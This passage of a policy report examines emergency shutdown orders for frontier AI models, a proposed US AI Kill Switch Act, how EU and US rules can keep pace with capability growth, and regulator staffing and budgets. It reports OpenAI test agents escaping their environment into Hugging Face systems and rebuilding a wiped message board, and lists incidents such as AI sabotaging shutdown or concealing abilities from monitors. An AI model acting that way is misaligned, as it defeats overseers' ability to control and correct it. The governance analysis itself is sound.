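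How long an order should last is a harder question. Rasser puts the 72-hour review before the order, so a dangerous model could stay online for three days. In the most urgent cases, it would be better for the regulator to order the model offline first and let the order lapse after 72 hours unless the review supports it. The regulator could then extend the order to 30 days if it gave written reasons, and beyond that only if it had new evidence.

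These limits would not have shortened the June shutdown by much. It lasted 18 days, well within Rasser's 30-day limit, and even a ten-business-day limit like the SEC's would have expired on 29 June, only a day before Lutnick withdrew the controls. The limits would mainly have helped by making the government state its case within days.

If an order lapses automatically, a missed deadline could let a dangerous model return, which is the same weakness as in automatic licence approval. An FDA clinical hold, by contrast, stays in place until the agency lifts it. Rasser puts the burden of proof on the government throughout, while Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to prove safety before release. A reasonable middle course is to require the government to prove that the flaw exists. The model should then stay offline until the developer proves that its fix works.

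The aviation model is the best of the four for appeals. Under it, the order stays in force, but a separate body decides within days whether there was a real emergency. Customers should be able to submit evidence too, since Legion told the court that losing access was threatening its survival as a business.

Finally, the regulator should publish a short notice on the day it acts, stating the model's name, the legal authority, the general type of risk, when the order expires and what would end it sooner. Technical details can wait until the developer has fixed the flaw. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the June order never appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The public learned what the letter contained only because reporters obtained it.

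### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July that would write a stop power into law. They did so days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). In August, Lieu called on Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

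The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would apply to a company that offers an AI system to others through a hosted service or similar means. The company would be covered only if it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year and the computing power used to develop the system cost more than $100 million at market prices. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA, would have to update these definitions every year.

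Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
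- It conceals an ability, intention or action from the people or tools monitoring it.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could determine that such an incident has occurred and order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users, and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check.

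The company would have 48 hours to petition the department to reconsider, and the petition would fail if the department did not answer within five days. The periods are the same as in aviation, but there a separate body judges the petition, while under the bill the department that issued the order would do so. The company could go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order would have no expiry date, and the department would have to report to Congress but not to the public.

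A company that ignores an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. For the smallest company covered, $20 million is almost 15 times its average daily revenue from the system. A company earning $10 billion a year from a model takes in about $27 million a day, so paying the fine might be cheaper than shutting the model down. The bill also lets the Attorney General ask a court to intervene, which would probably matter more to such a company than the fine.

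The bill would not have helped in June, because the department could have acted only after an incident on the list. The fear was that people would misuse Fable, and nobody suggested that it had resisted shutdown or pursued its own goals.

It might not have covered the July break-in that prompted it, either. All four kinds of incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in a test when they escaped. The government could argue that the test ended once they reached another company's systems, much as the Commission might under the AI Act. Congress could more simply add that the exception ends when a system leaves its test environment.

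In other respects the bill is very broad. Read literally, it could allow an emergency order when an agent hides a small mistake from its monitor. The proportionality requirement should prevent absurd results, but a higher threshold for concealment would be safer than relying on every future Secretary's restraint.

### What an order can reach

Hosted models are the easiest to stop and to bring back. Anthropic still had Fable's weights, so it could repair the safeguards and switch the model back on. But a shutdown reaches beyond the developer's own website, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable through their clouds. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to search their internal tools, automated agents and software for anything that sent requests to the models. A hospital or bank may not know which of its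 systems depend on a model until they stop working. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider requiring a way to move such systems to a backup or an older version.

Internal use is harder to stop because outsiders can't see it. The June order denied Anthropic's foreign employees access to the models but let American staff continue using them. Rozenshtein warns that such a restriction could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. An order against internal use should therefore stop the risky activity, such as running agents with internet access, but let a small team study the model under supervision.

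Developers may also not know what they need to stop. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until July. After the company wiped its agents' message board, the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting. A regulator would therefore have had to halt the evaluations themselves.

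A stop order is hardest to enforce once a model's weights have been published. In mid-June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone copy it. NIST's evaluators later judged it comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. A government can order websites under its authority to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running the model, which would make it less convenient to use. But private copies would survive, as they did with LLaMA in 2023. The regulator therefore has to issue its stop order before the weights are published, so the developer must notify it early enough for it to test the model.

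## Updating the rules as the technology changes

Even a regulator that sees a model early can judge it only against the tests and thresholds in force at the time, and these go out of date quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models.

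At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in *t* months, which is a factor of about 1.2 over a 30-day review, 10 over a year and 100 over two years. The table shows how much task length would grow at the same rate in the time governments need to change rules.

| Change to the rules | Time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---:|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose AI models, from consultation to publication (2025) | About 3 months | 1.8 times |
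| Objection period for an EU delegated act | 3 to 6 months | 1.8 to 3.2 times |
| Amendment of the AI Act, from proposal to entry into force (2025–26) | 8 months | 5 times |
| EU code of practice, from first meeting to publication (2024–25) | 9 months | 6 times |
| The AI Act, from first draft to adoption (2021–24) | 38 months | 1,500 times |
| A US federal regulation | About 4 years | 10,000 times |

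The US figure is an average for 16 rules that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined in 2009. The quickest took about a year and the slowest nearly 14. The last two growth figures are not forecasts, because nobody knows whether the trend will hold that long.

AI technology changed while lawmakers were negotiating the EU's AI Act. The Commission's draft of April 2021 had no rules on general-purpose AI models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and lawmakers had to work out how to regulate such models while still arguing about the rest of the law. They reached a deal in December 2023 and adopted the Act in June 2024, according to a legal commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*.

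The pace has also increased. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. A regulator that reviews its tests every year now faces about as much growth between reviews as it would have in two years at the older rate.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's trend exaggerates progress, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter tasks and slower growth. This is a good reason not to read "10 times" as ten times more useful or dangerous. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because hacking is more like a benchmark than office work is. It is easy to check whether an attack works, and an attacker can fail many times and keep trying.

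Other evidence suggests that public models understate the pace of progress. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The models that contributed most to this were unreleased, so a regulator that bases its thresholds on released models will be working from old information.

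### How the EU changes its rules

Only the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can amend the AI Act, and the Commission must propose the change first. The Commission can change smaller details that lawmakers have delegated to it by adopting a binding measure called a delegated act. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission must use delegated acts to amend the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It can also update the criteria for designating individual models, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*.

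The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from each member state, adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council. Either can block it within three months, or extend that period by another three. If both announce early that they won't object, the act can take effect sooner, so in an emergency the whole process might take only weeks. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, but acts already in force would remain valid.

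Delegated acts can change which models the strictest rules cover and what their documentation must contain, but not the duties on systemic risk in Article 55 or the power to take a model off the market. If a new danger requires a duty that isn't in the Act, the Commission has to ask lawmakers to add it.

An implementing act, another kind of binding measure, sets uniform rules for applying a law. A committee of officials from the member states votes on the Commission's draft, and Parliament has no veto. If the AI Office finds the code of practice inadequate, the Commission can use an implementing act to impose common rules on how developers meet their duties. This is probably the Commission's strongest tool for changing technical detail, because the rules would bind companies that never signed the code, such as Meta.

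Revising the code is less formal. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendments, the Commission can no longer approve a code by implementing act. Instead, it consults the Board, assesses whether the code covers the duties in the Act and publishes its conclusion. This removes a vote, but the hard part is still getting experts and companies to agree on a text, and the voluntary code took longer to write than the binding amendments took to pass.

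Guidelines, which explain how the European Commission interprets the Act, are usually the quickest tool. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that a developer contesting its classification must use evidence about what its model can do, and that a smaller, more efficient version of a large model still counts as a general-purpose AI model if the large one did. But guidelines can be late too. The Act required guidelines on classifying high-risk systems by February 2026, and the Commission was still preparing them when it reviewed the Act's lists that year.

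A company can ask the EU's courts to annul a delegated or implementing act. It normally has two months to do so and must show at least that the act directly concerns it. It could argue, for example, that the Commission had changed an essential part of the law, which only lawmakers may do. Companies can rarely challenge an amendment of the Act directly, so they usually have to wait until the Commission applies it to them. Guidelines and the code are not binding, so a developer would instead challenge any resulting fine or order, arguing that the Commission had misread the Act.

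### How lawmakers slowed the AI Act down

The European Union's July 2026 amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, are also the best example of a legislature postponing its own rules. The Act's rules on high-risk AI systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If METR's trend continues, the length of the tasks AI can complete will have grown about 22 times by December 2027 and 100 times by August 2028.

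Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because the technical standards and official guidance that companies needed were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. They thought applying the rules anyway would cost companies more than was justified. The delay points to a weakness in having legislatures pass broad duties and leave the details to specialists, because a law that is ready may have to wait for those details.

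The delay did not affect the duties on frontier models, which the Commission began to enforce in August as planned. The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026.

Companies still had a difficult eight months, because until the summer they had to choose between preparing for rules that would probably not apply and betting that lawmakers would finish the amendments in time. The Commission proposed the package on 19 November 2025 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Parliament voted for amendments in March and adopted the agreed text on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The law came into force on 27 July, six days before the original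 deadline.

### How US agencies change their rules

The United States has no frontier AI regulator, but if Congress created one, it would probably work under the general law on federal agencies. The standard method is notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, often for 30 to 60 days, and then publishes a final rule that responds to the important ones. Research and internal review account for most of the four years in the table.

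| Tool | When it takes effect | How a company could challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice-and-comment rule | Usually at least 30 days after final publication | The agency lacked authority, ignored important evidence or failed to answer major comments |
| Rule issued under the good-cause exception | As soon as the agency publishes it | There was no good reason to skip public comment |
| Interim final rule | Usually at once, with comments afterwards | As above, and the agency may also have to defend how it handled the later comments |
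| Guidance | On publication, but without binding force | It is really a binding rule, so the agency should have taken comments first |
| Licence condition | When the agency issues or changes the licence | The evidence doesn't support it, or the company had no fair hearing |
| Benchmark kept outside regulation | When the testers adopt it | Difficult until an agency uses a result against the company |

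The good-cause exception lets an agency skip public comment when it would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The FAA regularly relies on it for urgent safety directives. Agencies often use the exception to issue an interim final rule, which applies while the agency collects comments and decides whether to revise it. In November 2021 the health department used one to require staff at many healthcare facilities to be vaccinated. The Supreme Court let the rule take effect in January 2022 and accepted that waiting for comments would have led to more deaths during the winter.

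An AI regulator could use this exception for a sudden discovery, such as a new way around the safeguards of several models. Its case would be weaker for routine updates, because courts are sceptical of agencies that wait too long and then claim urgency. A regulator that has known for years that AI improves quickly can't easily describe the next improvement as a surprise. Congress would do better to give the regulator an express power to update its tests by a shorter procedure.

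The government can change export controls even faster, because Congress has exempted them from ordinary rulemaking and most of the usual court review. This helps explain how the Commerce Department could act against Anthropic within a day. Rules made this way can also be withdrawn quickly. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued an interim final rule that put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it.

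Licence conditions may suit frontier AI best, because there are few developers and the regulator can deal with each of them directly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened security at power plants by sending every operating plant orders in February 2002 that took effect immediately. The general regulation that made similar requirements permanent did not come out until March 2009. Only a regulator with a licensing system can update rules by amending licences, which is a practical argument for licensing that has little to do with blocking releases.

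Keeping benchmarks outside regulation also makes them easier to update. When a US regulation refers to an outside standard, it adopts only the edition that the government approved, and later editions don't apply until the agency amends the regulation. If a rule named a particular NIST test, developers could keep using it after models had learned to pass it easily. The classified US benchmark for cyber capabilities avoids this problem because officials can change it without amending a regulation. A public regulator could do the same more openly by keeping individual questions secret but publishing what each test measures, which result triggers a requirement and when the test last changed.

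### Rules that adjust by themselves

Some proposals tie requirements to what models can do, to avoid having to rewrite the rules repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues wanted the strictest rules to start automatically when models reach certain capability milestones. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) gives a more detailed version for models that developers use internally. It borrows from Basel III, the international banking rules that make banks hold more capital when they take more risk. Developers would join voluntarily at first, and governments could later make the system compulsory.

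Mehta's main measure estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

**ECAR = C × A × R**

*C* is the effective computation used in training, *A* is the model's autonomy, and *R* is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems that it can affect. *A* and *R* both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level seen in the industry so far. A model with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.05 has a score of 0.04 × *C*. If its developer connects it to many more systems and its reach rises to 0.5, the score becomes ten times higher. The higher score would trigger stronger requirements, such as tighter limits on network access, a slower rollout or an outside audit, without anyone having to write a new rule.

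Mehta combines this with a score for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure and a count of the hours experts have spent attacking it. An hour with full access to the model counts five times as much as an hour with ordinary access. The weights are placeholders. Under Mehta's plan, requirements would normally follow recent trends, measured over weeks or a few quarters to match the speed of AI progress. If a model crossed a dangerous threshold that the regulator had announced beforehand, controls could tighten immediately.

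Without a minimum value for reach, the formula would rate a model in a sealed test environment as almost harmless, because its reach is close to zero. Mehta therefore sets a minimum for capable models, which should probably be quite high after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026. The formula also measures autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leading models. This keeps the scale current, but if every model becomes twice as autonomous, none of their autonomy scores will change, so a regulator would need some fixed limits as well.

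Any capability trigger also depends on a test that shows whether a model has reached the threshold, and such tests are becoming expensive. The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and easily cost over $1 million. At the current rate, the length of task that models can complete would grow from 27 hours to 32 in about a month. A year later, evaluators would need tasks ten times as long, and timing people on them would take 32,000 hours.

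The law has to specify what happens when a test can no longer show that a model is below a threshold. The safer default is to apply the stricter requirements until someone develops a better test, since developers would otherwise benefit whenever testing fell behind the technology.

#### Broad duties and principles

Legislators can also put a broad duty in the statute and leave the technical detail to documents that are easier to change. Article 55 of the AI Act partly does this by requiring developers to evaluate models with up-to-date methods. A developer that used 2024 tests on a 2026 model might therefore break the law even though the Act's text had not changed.

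*From Turing to Tomorrow* proposes going further in Britain, with a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. Under this approach, the law sets the outcomes companies must achieve, and the regulator decides whether their methods are good enough. One principle might require frontier developers to keep the risk of mass casualties acceptably low. Developers would then have to deal with a new kind of attack as soon as they learned of it, even if no rule covered it yet.

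Britain's experience with this kind of regulation is mixed. Its financial regulator promoted a principles-based approach before the 2008 banking crisis, but in 2009 its chief executive admitted that the approach did not work with people who had no principles. Banking rules afterwards put much more weight on numbers such as capital ratios, and these are the rules Mehta wants to adapt. A principles-based AI regulator would need enough expert staff to disagree with a developer's judgement, and some fixed requirements for developers that argue in bad faith.

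A preference for flexibility can also become a reason to delay decisions. British governments spent years relying on existing regulators and general principles. The government elected in 2024 promised legislation on the most powerful models, but had not delivered it when *From Turing to Tomorrow* appeared in July 2025.

#### Reviews and expiry dates

Scheduled reviews are meant to stop a regulator from forgetting old rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission checks the AI Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year. A broader evaluation is due by August 2028 and then every four years. Four years is far too long for frontier models, and the duty to update the 10^25 threshold has no deadline. The threshold had not changed by July 2026. A requirement to confirm or change it every six months, with published reasons, would take very little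 work.

Expiry dates are stronger, because a rule ends unless someone renews it, but they can also remove protection by accident. In the United States, a programme run by CISA required sites with dangerous chemicals to protect the chemicals from terrorists. Congress failed to renew the programme's legal authority before it expired on 28 July 2023, and CISA lost the power to inspect the sites. An AI law would be safer if it put expiry dates on particular tests and thresholds and made the regulator's basic powers permanent. If the regulator missed the date for renewing a test, the test could stay in force, with developers also required to show that it still worked for their model.

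### Whether companies could still plan ahead

The main objection to updating the rules often is that companies need to know them before they invest. A developer may spend months and hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, and a new requirement halfway through could make some of that work useless. Investors may demand higher returns if they can't predict what a regulator will want. Large companies can hire people to follow every change, so frequent updates may also favour them over smaller competitors.

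Supporters of fast rules can reply that companies can plan around a published procedure without knowing the exact result. Under Mehta's scheme, a developer would know in advance which measurements lead to which safeguards. Central banks change interest rates several times a year, and businesses cope because they know who decides, when and on what grounds. The comparison is limited, though, because a change in interest rates rarely makes a finished product illegal.

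Slow rules have not given AI companies much certainty either. European companies spent eight months unsure whether the high-risk rules would apply in August 2026. In June, Anthropic lost two products within days of release under an order that cited no published safety standard. When lawmakers leave a gap in the rules, officials facing an urgent problem may use whatever law they can find, which is harder for companies to plan for than an updated test.

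The objection is strongest for requirements that take a long time to meet. A developer can run new tests in days, but it may need a year to rebuild the security of a data centre. A regulator should therefore give more notice of requirements that take longer to meet. It could change its tests every month or two, give six months' notice of new safeguards and allow longer for construction. For routine changes, it could judge a model by the rules that applied when training began. It would need an exception for newly discovered dangers, and should have to publish its evidence whenever it used that exception, because otherwise companies could not rely on the notice periods.

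Broad principles are less predictable than detailed rules that the regulator updates often, because a company may not learn what a principle means until the regulator punishes someone for breaking it. The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a set of detailed practices that the regulator accepts as good enough. The EU's code of practice is a weak version, because a company that follows it can still face an investigation. A stronger one would protect a developer from fines for a fixed period, perhaps six months, but would still let the regulator order changes to a dangerous model. Small developers would benefit most, because they could follow the published practices without hiring a team to guess what the regulator wants.

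## Staff and budget

A regulator that rewrites its tests every month or two needs specialists, whom governments struggle to hire and keep. In a 2024 University of Oxford comparison, the FDA's budget was $6.7 billion and the US AI Safety Institute's was $10 million.

The comparison shows how low a priority AI testing was for the US government, but it is a poor guide to how much an AI regulator needs. The FDA is responsible for more than 20,000 approved prescription drugs, along with vaccines, medical devices and most of the American food supply, while an AI regulator might deal with a few dozen models a year.

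Cost per product is a better guide. In fiscal 2026 the FDA charged about $4.7 million to review a new drug application that relied on clinical data, so CAISI's annual budget would have paid for two reviews. At that price, reviewing 40 models a year would cost about $190 million, or 19 times CAISI's budget. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) spends roughly $10 million a year for each of the country's 94 commercial reactors, although some of that goes to regulating fuel plants, waste and radioactive materials in hospitals.

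### What governments spend now

The figures for the four older regulators in this table are rounded and date from around 2024, before the Trump administration cut federal staff.

| Body | Annual budget | Staff | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10–11 million | Probably under 85 | Congress |
| UK AI Security Institute | Roughly $60–80 million | About 250 in 2025 | UK government |
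| EU AI Office | €46.5 million at its start | About 145 | EU budget |
| NRC | $940 million | 2,900 | Almost entirely fees |
| FAA's aviation safety office | $1.7 billion | Over 7,000 | Congress, largely from aviation taxes |
| SEC | $2.1 billion | 5,000 | A charge on share sales |
| FDA | $6.7 billion | 18,000 | Nearly half from fees |

The British range comes from two press comparisons. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the institute's.

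CAISI's allocation has hardly changed since 2024. For fiscal 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI, but no more than $10 million of that on CAISI, according to the budget tracker Federal Budget IQ. Congress also gave NIST $663 million that year for projects its members had chosen, about 66 times CAISI's maximum.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the administration has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, even though the request would cut NIST's laboratories by 14% overall. The money is meant partly for testing models for cyber, chemical and biological threats and partly for promoting "global adoption of American AI". In April, members of the House asked for "full resourcing" of NIST's work on AI (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026), but the centre's budget was still $10 million in November.

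The bill in Congress to give CAISI a legal basis would provide $20 million a year, less than the administration requested. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody could say exactly what CAISI would need, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported the amendment, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the centre could use more money. Given this support, the low figure seems to result more from inertia than from opposition.

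The EU has more staff, but only some of them work on frontier models. A Commission official said the whole AI Office had about 145 people, according to the Swedish news report *EU blir världens AI-polis* (Dagens PS), but these include people who promote AI research and European industry. The two units that enforce the Act have 71 people (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). One of them, the AI safety unit, oversees the most capable models and had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

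In June, Virkkunen gave a slightly higher count of over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The difference may come from people leaving over the summer or from who was counted as a member.

A researcher quoted by Dagens PS estimated that supervising the most capable models would probably take over 150 people. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for general-purpose AI models by 2030. The Office had about 85 people in late 2024, when Voss called for more than 200 to work on the AI rules, and it has grown since. But even if the Commission fills all of the roughly 40 enforcement posts it plans for 2027 and nobody leaves, the two units will have only about 111 people in total.

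Limits on staff and money have already hampered enforcement of the EU AI Act, according to a New York Times investigation based on more than 20 interviews and summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The investigation found that fears about Europe's competitiveness were also a cause, which a bigger budget would not fix.

### Why governments struggle to hire

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the Office advertised jobs in 2025 paying between $55,000 and $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, so these salaries are good by most European employers' standards. But technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. Most American civil servants cannot earn more than about $200,000, and Kratsios told Congress that the experts who test models could easily make more in the private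 sector.

Slow hiring may do as much damage as low pay, because it drives away people who were willing to accept less. The EU process takes several months, and some candidates take other jobs while they wait. Applications to be the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following September. The Commission eventually appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor. The AI safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal, a Croatian news site. The head of the whole Office ran the unit during that time, including while experts were finishing the code of practice.

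The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises the posts for 2027. Candidates must be EU citizens, know two official EU languages and pass a multiple-choice test from the EU's central recruitment office. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of no more than six. The Commission may postpone or cancel the hiring, depending on the EU's budgets. A machine-learning engineer would have to give up a secure job for a one-year contract, and anyone who stayed for the full six years would have to leave when they knew the Act best.

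The citizenship rule excludes most of the world's AI specialists, including British and American ones. There is also informal pressure to balance staff nationalities. Many of the Europeans who qualify have moved to the United States or prefer London or Paris to Brussels.

Britain's institute, by contrast, pays above normal civil service rates and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Its founders freed it from much of the usual government procedure. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical. At least two people left the EU AI Office for the British institute that year.

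But Britain loses people too. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Axios (*Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*) that British officials he was working with had several times left for OpenAI with two weeks' notice or less. If only one person understands a test, their departure can stop a review halfway. The EU unit has also lost a specialist it recruited in early 2025, who had carried out safety evaluations for OpenAI.

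Kratsios wants CAISI to recruit people for "tours of duty", in which they work for the government for a few years and then leave. The government cannot match private careers, but this arrangement brings in people who know how the newest models work. It suits testing better than enforcement, because a case against a developer can last longer than a tour. A regulator would need permanent investigators and lawyers, while its testers could serve short tours.

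Legislators can also change the pay rules. Congress lets the SEC and several banking regulators pay more than the civil service scales allow, because they compete with Wall Street for staff. An AI regulator has a stronger case for the same treatment. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain wants the European Commission to offer secure contracts as well as competitive pay. Secure contracts would cost little and might matter more than salary to someone who would have to move a family.

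### What a licensing body would cost

A rough budget shows what drives the cost. All the inputs here are invented, so only the way they interact deserves much trust.

If the regulator reviews 40 models a year and each review takes 12 specialists 30 working days, that is 360 person-days per review and 14,400 a year. If each specialist spends 200 days a year on reviews, after holidays, training and meetings, the regulator needs 72 of them. Investigating breaches, going to court and monitoring models after release might take another 72 people, bringing the total to about 150.

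The doubling has some support, because the EU's AI safety unit makes up about half of the EU's 71 enforcement staff. The total is also close to both outside estimates for the EU. This is weak confirmation, because the total depends on how many people each review needs. Six people per review would give 72 staff and 24 would give 288, and nobody has run enough full reviews to know which is right.

By the same arithmetic, the 36 people in the EU's unit could carry out 20 reviews a year if they did nothing else. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 with a smaller budget than this example assumes, but it tested for particular dangers and did not have to judge a whole safety case or defend its decision in court.

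If each person costs $250,000 a year, including pension and office space, all 144 cost $36 million. Computing and new tests cost $500,000 per review, which adds $20 million. Secure facilities and outside specialists add another $10 million. The total is $66 million a year, which is within the range of the British institute's budget and two-thirds of what Obernolte thinks CAISI needs. The table shows how the total changes when one input changes.

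| Change | Staff | Annual cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 144 | $66 million |
| Twice as many reviews | 288 | $122 million |
| Reviews take twice as long | 288 | $102 million |
| Each employee costs twice as much | 144 | $102 million |
| Computing and tests cost twice as much | 144 | $86 million |
| Computing and tests cost ten times as much | 144 | $246 million |

Doubling the number of reviews would raise the budget more than doubling any other input, because it would increase both staff and computing costs. The number of reviews depends largely on how the law defines a new model. Ten developers that each release four models a year would need 40 reviews, but if the law treats every update as a new model, the same companies could easily need 200. Salvador's idea of repeating only a sample of the tests after minor changes would therefore save more money than any cut to salaries.

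Testing is the input most likely to grow much more than twofold, because evaluators need longer and more expensive tasks as models improve. A regulator could use the same tasks in many reviews, but it would have to keep replacing them. A budget that looks generous in the first year could be too small by the third, even if the number of models stayed the same.

Better pay would be affordable. If the regulator spent $1 million a year on each of its 72 reviewers, enough to come close to many private offers, its total cost would rise by $54 million, to $120 million, which is still less than 2% of the FDA's budget. Raising pay that far would be politically difficult because the US president earns $400,000 a year and few members of Congress want to vote to pay officials more than that.

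Staffing for the average workload also causes delays when several developers submit models at once. Seventy-two reviewers make six teams of 12, and 40 reviews a year keep all six busy all the time. If nine developers submit models in the same week, three of them wait about six weeks before anyone starts. Two spare teams would cost about $6 million a year and shorten most queues. They would sometimes have no models to review, but they could use that time to improve the tests and respond to urgent reports of dangerous flaws.

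Thirty working days is also longer than the 30 calendar days that the US government's voluntary system allows. Fitting the same work into 30 calendar days, or about 21 working days, would require 17 people per review. In theory, the number of person-days would stay the same, but larger teams spend more time coordinating, and some tests take the same time however many people work on them.

### Who should pay

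Taxpayers fund CAISI and the AI Office. A publicly funded regulator doesn't depend on the companies it supervises for money, but legislatures are slow to approve its budget. Congress was still completing the fiscal 2026 budget in January, more than three months after the fiscal year began. Obernolte argued for more money in July 2026, the same week that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. An agency funded this way may wait a year or more before it can hire people in response to such an event.

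*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the advocacy group ControlAI, proposes an independent US agency that would license training, large data centres and applications. The agency would charge developers fees meant "to ensure prompt regulatory action". The document cites the FDA as its model.

The FDA's experience supports part of that claim. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that the agency uses mainly to hire reviewers, and in return it has committed to deadlines for most decisions. The Government Accountability Office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. However, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. If their analysis is right, some reviewers were approving drugs to meet the deadline, but FDA staff disputed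 it.

The NRC, which regulates nuclear power, also charges fees but does not have the same record of speed. It must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, and it bills applicants more than $300 for each hour its staff spend on their case. Hourly billing gives the regulator no financial reason to finish, and applicants lose both time and money when a review is long. After complaints, Congress cut the rate for developers of advanced reactors by more than half in 2024. The extra reviewers and the deadlines probably made drug reviews faster, and taxes could have paid for both.

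Frontier developers could afford fees. The $66 million budget spread over 40 reviews comes to $1.65 million each, about half a percent of the cost of a $300 million training run. The regulator could waive the fee for small companies, as the FDA does for a small firm's first application.

Charging for each review has two drawbacks besides the risk that the regulator becomes too friendly to the developers that fund it. It gives developers another reason to describe a new model as a minor update. It also makes the regulator's income unstable, because there are so few developers. If one of them postpones four releases, the regulator loses a tenth of its fees but still has to pay its staff, and it may need them that year to investigate the postponements.

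An annual levy avoids both problems, since a developer pays the same whether it submits one model or ten. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the Commission can charge each large online platform an annual levy of up to 0.05% of its worldwide net income to cover the cost of supervision. That formula would work badly for AI, because a company that makes a loss pays nothing, and a developer can lose money for years while training some of the world's most capable models. A levy based on revenue, or on the computation a company uses for training, would be harder to escape. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would cover the example budget if developers had combined sales of $66 billion.

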